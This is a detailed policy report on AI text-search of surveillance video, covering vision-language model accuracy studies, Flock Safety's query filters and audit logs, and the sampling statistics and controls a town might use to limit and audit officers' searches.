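To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the software misses 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another, a tester needs about 430 independent sightings from each. A dozen volunteers can't provide that by passing 40 times each, because repeated passes by the same person aren't independent. A small town should therefore ask the vendor for a larger study, including error rates for each group and query type, and use its own volunteers to look for gross failures.

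### VESSI: four models on crime footage

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on a task close to police work. Two of the team work in the research centre of CY4GATE, an Italian company, and the others are at universities. Their system takes one frame a second and asks a VLM a yes-or-no question about it. If the answer is yes and the model's confidence is high enough, an investigator can look at the frame.

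The footage came from UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance videos. The team used 950 videos from 13 categories, such as robbery, fighting and arson, totaling almost 34 hours. They ran four models with about 7 billion parameters each and asked every question in three ways. The simplest was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The second asked whether the frame showed something that could be interpreted as fighting, and the third asked whether a human observer could reasonably conclude that the frame showed fighting.

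| Model | Crime videos flagged | Frames flagged in them | Hit rate | False-match rate | Normal videos flagged, per query | "Time saved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 99% | 83% | 95% | 82% | 62% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% | 62% | 78% | 55% | 39% | 74% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74% | 27% | 41% | 18% | 10% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 67% | 16% | 25% | 6% | 2% | 85% |

InstructBLIP flagged nearly every crime video, but only because it answered yes to most queries. It also flagged 62 per cent of normal videos when asked about crimes that weren't in them. Qwen2.5-VL was much more selective, but missed three quarters of the frames in which a person could see the crime.

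UCF-Crime labels whole videos, not single frames, so the first column can't show how many crimes the models found. If a model flags one frame of an empty street in a video labelled "shooting", the whole video counts as flagged. The team therefore labelled 5,909 frames from 65 videos by hand and used those labels to calculate the hit rates and false-match rates in the table. This was a sensible remedy, although the sample had only five videos per crime.

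Results also varied widely between crimes, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 87 per cent of the fighting and robbery videos, but only 33 per cent of the abuse videos and 23 per cent of the shooting videos. The wording of the question mattered too. With the second version, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the hand-labelled frames, and its hit rate fell to 17 per cent.

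Cavasin and colleagues write that the most reliable model reduced review time by more than 85 per cent. But they compared the computer's processing time with the playing time of the video, and did not time anyone reviewing the results. By this measure, InstructBLIP saves the most time, but an investigator checking everything it flagged would still have to view 83 per cent of the frames.

The team also combined its measures into a single score, which rewards flagging many crime videos and working fast, and penalises models that answer "yes" too often. Qwen2.5-VL came first with 1.60, and LLaVA-1.5 was second with 1.19. A model as fast as Qwen2.5-VL that answered "no" to every question would score about 1.35 and place second. The ranking agrees with the hand-labelled false-match rates, but a buyer should look at the separate numbers.

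Even the lowest false-alarm rate would be a problem for a standing alert. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 0.07 per cent of the frames in normal videos. At that rate, a camera that supplies one frame a second would produce about 60 false alerts a day for each question, though several might come from the same scene.

### Results from stronger models

Newer models than the four in VESSI do better, but the gains vary a lot between tasks.

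*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on short surveillance clips. With one typical prompt, which asked in general terms whether a three-second clip showed anomalous behaviour, the model found 4 per cent of the anomalous clips. When the same prompt also named the kinds of behaviour to look for, the model found 53 per cent, and 81 per cent of its alerts were correct. A town that wants alerts for falls should therefore ask about falls. A vague request for "anything suspicious" is worse for civil liberties and, on this evidence, also works badly.

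*CCTVBench* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell events from near misses. It pairs each of 305 real videos of traffic accidents with a generated version in which the accident doesn't happen. The model answers the same two questions about each video, one describing what happened in the real video and the other describing a plausible alternative. Only one of the four answers should be yes. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had a balanced accuracy of 70 per cent on single questions, but got all four answers right for only 26 per cent of pairs. Some drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each 70 per cent reliable will all be right only 24 per cent of the time. But an investigator who wants to know whether a car hit a cyclist or only passed close by needs a model that can recognise both cases.

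The more recent GPT-6 Astra correctly answered about two thirds of the questions in *OmniCompass* (2026), a benchmark of general videos, but located only about 30 per cent of the moments it was asked to find. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a newer model, answered slightly more questions correctly and located 25 per cent of the moments. A search tool could therefore correctly report that someone left a bag behind but send the investigator to the wrong minute. Security footage may be easier or harder than these videos, so a town that buys a product with a newer model should run its own test before relying on the model's reputation.

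### Whether unreliability protects anyone

Some people may find these error rates reassuring, because nobody can watch a whole city with a system that produces 60 false alerts a day per camera, and staff will soon ignore it. In an extreme case, Rashidi's detectors typically produced almost 32,000 false alarms an hour, or about nine a second, when he set them to catch 90 per cent of unusual frames. Most alerts about abandoned objects in the French experiment were also false.

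This argument works fairly well for standing alerts, where each false alarm takes up staff time. It is much weaker for searches, because the user looks at a few results and stops when one seems right. A wrong result may look convincing because the software selected it for resembling the description. Lindsey Isaacs went to jail even though her car was the wrong colour. If people act on plausible results, a higher error rate means more harm to people unconnected to the search.

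Errors also give the least protection against a user who knows the target. A stalker who gets nine strangers and his former wife among ten results will recognise her at once, whereas a police officer looking for a stranger may pick the wrong person. A low hit rate doesn't protect someone who stays in view either. If the software recognises her in only a quarter of the frames, and the errors are independent, it will find her at least once in ten frames 94 per cent of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to go together, so the real figure would be lower, but the software gets another chance when she passes the camera again the next day.

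An error rate differs from a design limit or a permission limit because nobody chose it or promised to keep it. On the SA-Co Gold subset, the strongest earlier detector scored 24.6, SAM 3 scored 54, and SAM 3 with AI verifiers scored 62. If the town still has last year's footage, a person the software couldn't find in it may be easy to find after the next update.

Poor accuracy is still a good reason to refuse a feature. If searches for people without helmets mostly return people with helmets, the town gets little benefit and still exposes cyclists to false accusations. The town should switch off that type of search until a new test and a new risk assessment both support allowing it.

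## Limiting what users may search for

Once the town decides to refuse a type of search, it needs a way to enforce that decision. A limit can act on the footage, the model, the query or the user. The table's last column matters most to an assessor because a limit gives no protection against someone who can lift it.

| Acts on | Safeguard | What it stops | What it costs | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
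| Footage | Blurring people before storage | Searches for faces, and for clothing if the blur covers the body | Evidence about suspects and missing people | For old footage, nobody; for new footage, an administrator |
| Footage | Leaving people out of the index | Text searches for people | Staff have to watch video to find someone | Anyone who can index the stored video again |
| Footage | Short storage | All searches of older footage | Evidence of crimes that victims report late | For deleted footage, nobody; for new footage, whoever sets the period |
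| Model | Fixed phrase list | Searches for anything not on the list | Useful searches that nobody foresaw | Whoever can update the model |
| Query | Filter that blocks | Phrases the filter recognises as forbidden | Legitimate searches that it blocks by mistake | The vendor, sometimes the customer |
| Query | Warning | Some careless searches | A few seconds | The user, by clicking "continue" |
| User | Roles | Searches by people without the right role | Delay while they ask a colleague | An administrator |
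| User | Required case number | Searches with no case behind them | Paperwork, and delay in emergencies | An administrator or the vendor |
| User | Approval by a second person | Searches the approver finds unjustified | Staff time | An administrator, or an approver who agrees to everything |

### Limits on the footage

Deleting footage prevents a curious employee, the vendor and a hacker alike from searching it, provided that the operator also deletes the index and backups. The ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* quotes Flock as saying that roughly 90 per cent of searches happen within a week of the recording. Cutting storage from 30 days to seven would therefore remove 77 per cent of the stored data but affect only about 10 per cent of searches. The ACLU recommends 48 hours, but Flock's figure doesn't show how many searches that would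 affect.

Blurring works only if it happens before storage. If the town keeps a clear copy for the police, anyone with access to that copy can search it. Blurring faces still leaves coats, crutches and pushchairs visible, and a text search can find people by those.

Leaving people out of the index is the weakest of these measures on its own, since anyone with the stored video can index it again within hours. The town also has to check exactly what the index leaves out, because an index without crops of pedestrians may still contain embeddings of whole frames that show them.

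### Closing an open model

A developer can turn an open-vocabulary detector back into one with a fixed list. *YOLO-World* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this called "prompt-then-detect". Someone writes a list of phrases in advance, called an *offline vocabulary*, and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding. The developer then builds these embeddings into the detector's weights and removes the text encoder.

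The detector then scores each region of the picture against every stored phrase:

score(region, phrase) = α × cosine(region, phrase) + β

If the list of search phrases contains "car", "bicycle" and "pedestrian", the system gives each region of the picture three scores, one for each phrase. An operator can't add "headscarf", because the installed software can't turn the word into an embedding. Before scoring, the network also uses the list to give more weight to parts of the picture that resemble a listed phrase.

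Cheng and colleagues designed this for speed, and their detector processed 52 images a second on an older Nvidia chip. It also gives an assessor a complete list to reread. The list works best with short phrases such as "delivery van", and less well with descriptions such as "man standing behind the van". *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that YOLO-World turns each expression into a single embedding, so it can't match individual words to attributes, positions or relations.

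Limiting users to a list of phrases is weaker than a true design limit if an update can change the list. The part of the network that analyses pictures was trained with a wide range of phrases, and it keeps what it learned whatever the list contains. Cheng and colleagues present the "flexibility to adjust the vocabulary as needed" as an advantage. They used OpenAI's public CLIP text encoder and didn't alter it during training, so a vendor can compute the embedding of a new phrase on any office computer. If an embedding has 512 numbers of two bytes each, twenty phrases take up about 20 kilobytes, less than most photographs. In the software from Ultralytics, a company that develops YOLO models, a developer can set the list with one command, `set_classes()`, without any new labelling.

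The list works like a design limit for an operator who has only the installed detector, but a vendor who can send updates can change it, so for the vendor it works like a permission limit. A town can at least make changes easier to notice by recording the model file's *hash* when it approves the model and comparing it with the file's hash after every update. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the file does.

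The town should also check what data leaves the camera. If the software sends region embeddings to a server, instead of only bounding boxes and labels, someone could later compare those embeddings with phrases that were never on the list. Removing the text box may not prevent unlisted searches either, because YOLOE-26 can also search using example pictures or a built-in vocabulary, according to Sapkota and Karkee.

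### How FreeForm filters searches

Flock kept the open text box in FreeForm and added a filter. According to Thomas, searches that contain slurs, sexual innuendo, or personal information such as a name return nothing, and searches that could affect First Amendment rights, such as freedom of speech and religion, trigger a pop-up warning. If the user continues, the system sends the search to a superior for auditing. As Thomas describes it, the search doesn't need the superior's approval to run, so the review may deter misuse but doesn't prevent it.

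Thomas is inconsistent about religious symbols. The warning rule seems to cover them, but he also writes that searches such as "Cross bumper sticker" and "Star of David" "should not return results". In the Dunwoody demonstration, the filter blocked "Star of David" and allowed "Cowboy hat". Thomas leaves out a difference that Koebler (2026) reports in *Flock City PD*. According to Flock's logs, the filter blocked a search for a person with a Star of David, but a user who searched for a vehicle with one saw a warning and could then proceed.

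The table lists more searches made from Flock's own accounts. Most come from *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, an analysis by HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that publishes Flock audit logs and is highly critical of the company.

| Search | Filter's response |
|---|---|
| Person with a Star of David | Block |
| Vehicle with a Star of David | Warning |
| Vehicle with a Trump bumper sticker | Warning |
| American flag | Warning |
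| German shepherd in the back of a pickup truck | Warning |
| Vehicle with a Dallas Cowboys sticker | No warning |
| Person with a yellow backpack | Allowed |
| Car with two occupants | Block |
| "Crazy looking car" | Block |

According to HaveIBeenFlocked, every search for political expression triggered a warning and then went through. The site contrasts this with a search for a "crazy looking car", which was blocked, and it is hard to see why the car search needs the stronger response. The warning on the dog search may have come from the word "German", because Flock trains the filter to detect nationalities.

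The blocks on searches about occupants make more sense, because Flock says its plate readers never allow searches for people. They also suggest an answer to the inventory's question of whether that rule is a design limit. If the software couldn't detect people inside a car, Flock would have little reason to block searches for them, so a filter probably enforces the rule at least partly.

These logs can't show how often the filter fails. HaveIBeenFlocked's analysis covers 606 searches, with 170 different text prompts, made between August and December 2025 by an account called "Flock Intelligence". A Flock spokesperson told Koebler that staff ran some of the demonstration searches to show police what not to search for. Such searches may trigger the filter far more often than ordinary police work does. In real use, 404 Media found that police searches for people sometimes mentioned race or signs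 of political affiliation. TechRadar reports that the software blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, but the blocks may be newer than those searches.

van Pelt, in *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*, makes a more basic objection. The filter doesn't stop Flock from building the index, and Flock can change or remove the filter without telling anyone. Van Pelt also claims that only the filter prevented the demonstration from producing a list of Dunwoody's Jewish residents. That goes too far, because the search could at most have found people whom a camera had recorded with a visible Star of David. But the main point holds. A blocked phrase is evidence of a permission limit, and Dunwoody's residents depend on Flock to keep it.

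### Filters on the stated reason

Flock has a separate filter for plate searches, which checks the reason an officer gives because a plate number doesn't show why the officer wants it. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) explains that if the reason concerns immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the system excludes the cameras of every agency that has the filter on. The search can still run on other agencies' cameras, so drivers are protected only on roads where the local agency uses the filter.

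In most places, an agency's administrator decides whether to switch the filter on, but Flock applies it automatically in states whose laws clearly forbid the searches it blocks. Flock did this across California in July 2025, according to its email to agencies there, and added a compulsory menu of offence types in December. Illinois had a similar filter a month before California. The ACLU reports that Flock agreed with Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, to filter requests for his state's data.

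The filter depends on officers giving an honest and specific reason. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026) notes that officers used to type the reason into an open text field, and the ACLU writes that the system accepted vague and even meaningless entries. The menu that replaced it fixed the meaningless entries, but the ACLU objects that it also gives officers a list of acceptable answers, whether or not they are true. One clear advantage of a menu is that if an officer picks a false offence, someone can check that specific claim against the case file.

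### Why word filters miss some searches and block others wrongly

A word filter misses harmful searches that use innocent words. The risk assessment's example, "woman with a blue pushchair", contains nothing to block, whoever types it. Searches for ordinary clothing, places and times can also single out a group without naming it. A longer list of forbidden words wouldn't solve this, because the harm comes from what the user already knows and intends.

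The filter *overblocks* when it refuses a legitimate search, such as one based on a family's description of a missing relative's headscarf or a witness's description of a robber's skin colour. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) states that automated moderation has a history of wrongly flagging content by and about marginalised groups. If a video filter has the same fault, police may find it harder to search for missing people from those groups.

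Overblocking can be common even if the filter is quite accurate. Suppose officers run 10,000 searches a month, of which 20 are improper in a way that shows in the wording. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would have these results:

- Improper searches blocked: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- Improper searches missed: 2
- Legitimate searches blocked: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

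The filter blocks more than five legitimate searches for each improper one. Officers who often see mistaken blocks may press for a looser filter. Changing some blocks into warnings makes these mistakes less disruptive, but it also lets users run improper searches by clicking past the warning.

A plain list of forbidden words is easy for an assessor to read, but it doesn't account for context. Flock's filter uses machine learning, which can recognise related wordings but makes it harder to predict which searches the filter will block. The town has to test such a filter because it can't read it as it would a word list.

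### No independent test of these filters

Nobody appears to have published a controlled, independent test of FreeForm's filter or of any other query filter for video search. Outsiders can't easily run one because such checks can run on Flock's servers, which WIRED's reporters couldn't see into when they reconstructed OS Investigate, as The Next Web notes. Flock also says it doesn't log queries prohibited by its filter on stated reasons, which removes another source of evidence.

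The closest comparable test covers Facebook's search box. In *Facebook's Search Interventions*, High chose 57 English words that should break Facebook's rules, along with their Spanish equivalents. She searched for them from two new accounts, cleared the search history between searches and recorded which words triggered a warning. Warnings appeared for 28 of the English words (49.1 per cent) but only 12 of the Spanish ones (21.1 per cent), a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

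High tested a social network rather than a police system, and she did so before Meta changed its moderation policies in January 2025. But her method needs only an account and a word list, so a town could copy it. The town would also need a second list, of words that shouldn't trigger a warning, to measure overblocking. High couldn't measure this because she tested only words that should trigger one. Both lists should contain full descriptions as well as single words, in each language the town's staff use.

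Such a test needn't expose anyone. The vendor can provide a mode that shows the filter's decision without running the search, or the town can use footage of volunteers. Someone outside the vendor's company should write the test phrases and keep some secret for the next test, so the vendor can't train the filter on all of them.

### Roles, case numbers and approval

Unlike a word filter, controls on users can take into account factors such as who is searching and for which case. If only four detectives may search for people, a traffic clerk can't look for a former partner, whatever words the clerk chooses. But the detectives can still misuse their access. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, cites a Washington Post count of more than 50 cases in which officers used plate-reader databases for unauthorised purposes, often to spy on wives, girlfriends or exes.

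Requiring a case number makes it riskier to enter a false reason for a search, because someone can compare the search with the case file. Fortune (2026) reports that Flock now requires a code from the police force's own records system, with an override for emergencies. The code shows that a case exists, but not that the person being searched for is connected to it.

Approval by a second person deals with that problem if the approver reads the file. It also takes the most time. If a sergeant spends three minutes on each request, 40 requests a day take two hours. A town could avoid most of this work by requiring approval only for searches for people, standing alerts and searches that reach other agencies' cameras. In an emergency, the officer could search first and the sergeant could review the search within a day.

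Approval also suits searches that a word filter handles badly. If a witness describes a robber as a Black man in a green coat, a filter can only block the phrase, warn about it or allow it. A sergeant reviewing the search can ask whether the description came from a witness and limit the search to the street and hour of the robbery.

### Who should be able to lift a limit

Flock Safety argues that controls should be adjustable because its customers work under different laws, which keep changing. Thomas (2025), in *Policy Pulse*, describes the challenge of complying with the laws of 50 states and wants local officials to decide access requests according to their own laws and values. A system locked to one state's rules might break another's, or prevent something that is legal and useful there. Adjustable software can also help protect people quickly, as when Flock changed its sharing interface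 to block new out-of-state sharing for every California agency.

Critics reply that a limit the customer can adjust protects residents only if the customer wants to protect them. The ACLU's main example is Flock's default storage period, which a police force can have extended on request if local law allows it. Adjustable controls also give a lot of power to whoever chooses the defaults. An article by ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a commentator named Atstupenas as saying that some platforms share data broadly by default. He mentions a police chief who hadn't known his own department had opted into nationwide searches.

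Some states are therefore setting limits by law. In September 2026, Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe issued rules that require police to state a legitimate purpose for each search, audit searches every month and delete records within 30 days unless they belong to an active investigation. An agency can't turn these limits off in its settings, although it could still violate them.

Lartey also describes a much stricter bill that Wyoming lawmakers have considered. It would ban plate readers from capturing anything except the plate, and require police to delete records within three minutes unless the plate was relevant to an investigation or a violation of the law. At 20 billion scans a month, a national network under that rule would hold about 1.4 million ordinary scans at any moment, instead of billions. With no picture of the rest of the car, a text search couldn't find bumper stickers or passengers,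 even if the vendor changed its model or filter.

The Wyoming bill would also seriously hinder police investigations. If someone reported a theft an hour later, the police would have no record of the cars that had passed, and a witness who remembered only a blue van with a roof rack couldn't help them search. The ban would apply to plate readers, so it wouldn't stop text searches of footage from ordinary video cameras.

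Flock's argument supports letting a customer tighten controls much more strongly than it supports letting the customer's administrator loosen them alone. A state can set a maximum storage period and a list of forbidden searches, and each town can choose stricter settings. The town's contract can apply the same principle to the vendor. An administrator may shorten storage, remove a phrase or block a search on the same day, but the council must approve longer storage, an added phrase or a weaker filter.

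## Auditing the searches people make

A filter can't stop a search that uses innocent words, and a sergeant can refuse only the requests that reach the sergeant, so the town also has to check what people searched for. With a closed-vocabulary detector, an auditor could mostly check that the software's category list hadn't changed. With a text box, the model and settings could be the same whether all twelve employees were doing their jobs or one of them was following a former partner. An auditor needs the query log to tell which is happening.

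### What the log has to hold

Flock's audit logs are a useful starting point because many police forces have released them under public-records laws. HaveIBeenFlocked's *How to Request Audit Logs* lists the columns in these logs. An agency's *organisation log* covers searches by its own staff, and its *network log* covers searches of its cameras by other agencies. The table compares what an auditor needs with the columns of the organisation log.

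| What the auditor needs | Why | Flock's organisation log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text of the query | It shows what the user was looking for | Yes |
| User | Misuse is often a pattern in one person's searches | Yes, but hidden in the network log |
| Reason and case number | Someone can compare them with the case file | Yes |
| Cameras searched | One camera outside an ex-partner's flat is different from the whole city | Only the number of cameras |
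| Results viewed | They show whom the user found, and which strangers the user looked at | No column |
| Action taken | It connects the search with a stop, an arrest or nothing at all | No column |
| Warnings and blocked attempts | A user may reword a blocked search and try again | A "Moderation" column |
| Model version | The same phrase can return different people after an update | No column |

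"Exact text" has to cover more than what the user types into the search box. If the product accepts an example picture, the log must keep the picture, because the search may contain no words. If an agent rewrites the request before searching, the log must keep both versions. For a standing alert, it must record the start, every edit, every notification and the end.

Flock keeps a separate event log for activity other than searches. It records changes to watch lists, sharing, users and cameras, and when someone opens a live stream. Only some agencies can export this log, so the town should check before signing that it will be able to.

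The log also has to be complete. *Secret Searches*, by van Pelt, describes problems with the released files from Flock's audit trail, which the company has called "tamper-proof". A national search should appear in the log of every participating agency. For June 2025, HaveIBeenFlocked, which van Pelt created, held 1,907,643 distinct records of searches that each covered more than 50,000 devices, but the largest file from any one source had only 382,998 of them, or 20 per cent.

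Part of that gap comes from the counting method. The site counts two records as separate if even one character differs, so an agency that shortens "Investigation" to "Inv" creates a second record of the same search. But van Pelt also found records with the same plate and case number under different officers in different states, which is harder to explain by redaction.

A town can test its own log by running 20 searches at known times and checking whether they appear in that log and in a neighbouring agency's. It can also ask for a log in which every entry contains the hash of the previous entry. An auditor who keeps a copy of the latest hash can then detect if anyone later changes or deletes an older entry.

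### Search text and stated reasons

A text prompt and a stated reason are different kinds of evidence. An officer who uses a text prompt to find a particular person has to describe them fairly accurately, because the prompt determines the results. The reason given for a plate search doesn't affect the results unless it triggers a filter, so the officer can write almost anything.

404 Media's July 2026 review of prompts found hundreds of FreeForm searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* gives more examples from the same review, including one that began "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair". Flock denies that anyone can search by race. The prompt shows that an officer tried to, but not whether the software used the word "white" when it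 ranked the results.

Most of these descriptions could have come from either a witness to a robbery or an officer with a personal interest in a stranger. The auditor can tell from the prompt whom the officer wanted to find, but needs the case file to learn why.

The EFF study examined the reasons officers gave for plate-reader searches. Between June 2024 and October 2025, more than 80 agencies ran hundreds of searches for which the stated reason contained "roma" or an ethnic slur for Romani people, often without mentioning a crime. The officers were looking for vehicles and used the ethnic term to explain why. They had not asked the software to find people who looked Romani. The study is therefore evidence of prejudice in how police describe and perhaps choose suspects, but not of what the cameras can recognise. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, came closest to using the software against a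 group when they entered the slur six times while using Convoy, a feature that finds vehicles travelling together.

These searches also reached other agencies' cameras. Three searches by the sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, covered 1,233 networks. The EFF found no sign that any of the thousands of agencies involved had objected.

When the EFF asked, several police forces promised to change their wording. The Sacramento force had reminded its team to be "mindful about how they document investigative reasons", and a representative in Irvine, California, suggested using a case number or a different term. Fairfax County, Virginia, which had run more than 150 of the searches, defended them and said its detectives had to use the terms already in the case files.

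If officers follow Irvine's suggestion, the next study will find fewer ethnic terms whether or not police have changed whom they suspect. A repeat would also be harder because, according to an email quoted in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), Flock removed the open-text reason from network logs in December 2025.

### Officers who tracked people they knew

The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers over misuse of plate readers. The investigation, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), describes a Georgia woman whose former boyfriend, the police chief of a small town, stalked her. According to TechSpot, the Post worked from police and court records, and 46 of the cases involved Flock.

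Other totals are higher because they cover more. Jarrett (2026) reports in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that a database kept by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm that litigates against plate readers, had 170 incidents in late August. These include cases in which police held innocent drivers at gunpoint after a camera misread a plate, so the 170 is not a count of corrupt officers.

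These figures don't show how common misuse is, because they include only cases that came to light. Georgia has about 3 per cent of the US population but 57 of the 170 incidents, or 34 per cent. Its officers may misuse the cameras more, or it may have more cameras, better audits or more attentive reporters. Flock told Senator Hawley that it doesn't keep "a single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse", according to TechSpot, and that its customers decide whether a search was justified.

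The known cases show that an auditor might look for repeated searches of the same plates. In *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*, van Pelt describes a police chief and a sheriff's deputy in Georgia who face stalking charges after audit tools flagged such searches. An auditor can spot this pattern without knowing anything about the officers' private lives.

### Attempts that leave no record

Flock Safety writes that its search filters don't "process, store, or log any prohibited queries". TechRadar reports that the agreement screen in Flock's AI search tool shows officers a notice that "all queries and metadata are recorded". The two statements concern different features, though they seem to contradict each other.

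The first is about the filters on the stated reason for a plate search, and the second is about the tool that searches by description. Flock's logs from Dunwoody, which HaveIBeenFlocked published, support the distinction. They contain FreeForm prompts labeled "block", such as "car with two occupants", so Flock's software recorded at least some text searches that it refused. Those prompts came from one of Flock's own accounts in 2025, so a town should still check that the software also records refused searches by its own officers.

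Thomas wrote in April 2026 that "every search in the Flock system is permanently logged". For plate searches, this is true only if a prohibited query doesn't count as a search. It's also unclear how much goes unrecorded, since a filtered search can still run on some agencies' cameras. Flock may mean that only the excluded agencies' logs omit the search, or that no log records it.

Suppose an officer looks up a plate, enters "immigration" as the reason, and sees that the filter has excluded most of the cameras. A minute later, the officer looks up the same plate and enters "theft". An auditor who sees both entries has good grounds to ask about the theft, but the second entry alone would look routine.

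One argument for Flock's approach is privacy, because a record that links a driver's plate to an abortion can itself harm the driver, especially if thousands of agencies receive a copy. But the software could keep the blocked attempt in the log of the officer's agency and show it only to the auditor.

### Flock's new checks and the ACLU's reply

Flock introduced Audit Assistance in April 2026. Flock says the tool monitors searches continuously and shows administrators any that "fall outside an agency's typical usage" (*Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool*, Police Magazine, 2026). The company described earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive". In August, it announced that this tool and several other optional controls would become compulsory (Rankin and Lauer, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, 2026). The table lists the ACLU's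 objections beside the changes.

| Flock's change | Status in autumn 2026 | The ACLU's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Assistance flags unusual searches | Compulsory for police by 1 January 2027; a feature that locks out the user was still in development in September | Nobody independent has evaluated it |
| Officers choose the offence from a menu | In use | They can pick an acceptable offence whether or not it's true |
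| Every search needs a case code | Compulsory by the end of the year; Flock flags emergency overrides for review | Officers easily got around earlier checks on the reason |
| Agencies choose the offences for which outsiders may search their data | Announced | This too relies on officers giving the real purpose |
| Default storage falls from 30 days to seven | Automatic for new customers; existing ones must opt in | A possible step forward, depending on how "Evidence Mode" works |

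The ACLU has a strong case against the older checks, which it says accepted even "hehehe" as the reason for a search. The ACLU of Maine adds that one Oregon police department entered "investigation" as the reason 111 times in September 2025. The new case codes will help only if an auditor looks them up.

The evidence on Audit Assistance is mixed. Flock says that agencies identified more misuse after it introduced the tool. In August 2026, the Savannah police department in Georgia fired six employees, four of them officers, whom it accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. The department said it had learned of this through Flock's audit function. The tool can therefore catch people, but the ACLU replies that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can say whether the tool catches 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent.

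A town could test how well its tool flags abusive searches by planting fake ones. A trusted officer might run 50 of them over several months, using volunteers' cars and descriptions, without telling whoever reviews the alerts. If the tool flagged 40, it would have caught 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 per cent. The result would apply only to the kinds of abuse the officer imitated.

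Comparing searches with an agency's typical usage can also miss bad habits that have become typical. The Fairfax County police, who ran and defended more than 150 searches with ethnic terms, were early testers of Audit Assistance. Flock doesn't say in its announcement whether the tool looks for such terms. If it looks only for departures from the norm, it could miss a practice that detectives have repeated for months.

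Deleting footage sooner protects the public but makes auditing harder. If the auditor reviews searches once a month and footage is kept for seven days, about three quarters of the clips will be gone by the time of the review. Evidence Mode could help because it preserves data from searches that have a case number. But the ACLU warns that Evidence Mode could keep huge amounts of data indefinitely if it preserves everything a search covers, not just the relevant matches. The town would do better to draw the audit sample every few days and preserve only the clips that the sampled users opened, until the auditor has finished.

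### How many searches to check

Suppose people run 50,000 searches a year and 0.2 per cent of them, or 100, are abusive. If an auditor checks n searches at random, the chance that all of them are legitimate is 0.998ⁿ, so

chance of finding at least one abusive search = 1 − 0.998ⁿ

For 200 searches, the chance is about 33 per cent. A 95 per cent chance requires n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.998, or about 1,500 searches. The table also shows the results if the auditor recognises only half of the abusive searches, for example because the others have a plausible case number. The last column assumes five minutes per search.

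| Searches checked | Chance of finding abuse | If the auditor recognises half | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 18% | 17 |
| 500 | 63% | 39% | 42 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 63% | 83 |
| 1,500 | 95% | 78% | 125 |

An auditor who checks 200 searches and finds nothing has learned very little, because this would happen two times out of three even with 100 abusive searches in the log. A larger random sample of 1,500 searches would include, on average, three of the 100 abusive ones, which is enough to show the town there is a problem but leaves the other 97 undiscovered.

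Targeted checks find more abuse for the same effort. Suppose the software lists every target that one user searched for at least five times in a month without a matching case. If the list covers 400 searches and 60 of them are abusive, the rate is 15 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. Checking 20 of the 400 takes less than two hours and gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one abusive search (1 − 0.85²⁰). These numbers are invented, but targeting helps wherever abusers repeat their searches.

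Repeated plate searches are easy to find because the plate is the same each time, but the wording of text queries can vary. Flock's own account in Dunwoody was used to search for a "Black Mercedes GL450 4MATIC" in October and November 2025, and by December for a "black Mercedes-Benz GLB 250 SUV". HaveIBeenFlocked thinks these searches were for the same vehicle, although they may have been tests. Software that counts identical phrases would have missed the connection. An auditor could instead compare the embeddings of the queries, as the search does with pictures, or check whether the user kept opening clips of the same person.

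Other searches worth checking first are:

- a second attempt soon after a warning or a block
- an emergency override to which nobody later added a case number
- a search for a person outside the user's working hours
- one case number on searches for people who seem unconnected
- a prompt or reason that mentions race, religion or a protest

A person has to read the results of these checks. For example, the EFF removed one agency from its list after learning that the word in question was someone's name. Officers may also learn the rules and stop at four searches instead of five, so the town still needs random checks. Doing 125 a month, or 1,500 a year, would take about ten hours a month.

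### Who should check

Supervisors should handle the daily alerts because they know the cases and can spot an odd search quickly. They shouldn't be the only reviewers, since the woman's stalker in the Post's investigation and one of the officers in van Pelt's account were both police chiefs.

The vendor sees every search but has a commercial interest in finding no misuse. After the Texas abortion search became public, Flock Safety audited all plate searches on its network and reported "not a single credible case" of the misuse that critics alleged. That result may be honest, but the company was investigating its own product. Flock's staff also run searches, and Dunwoody's police can't see the operators' names or case numbers in the logs of searches by "Flock Intelligence", so the city can't audit them.

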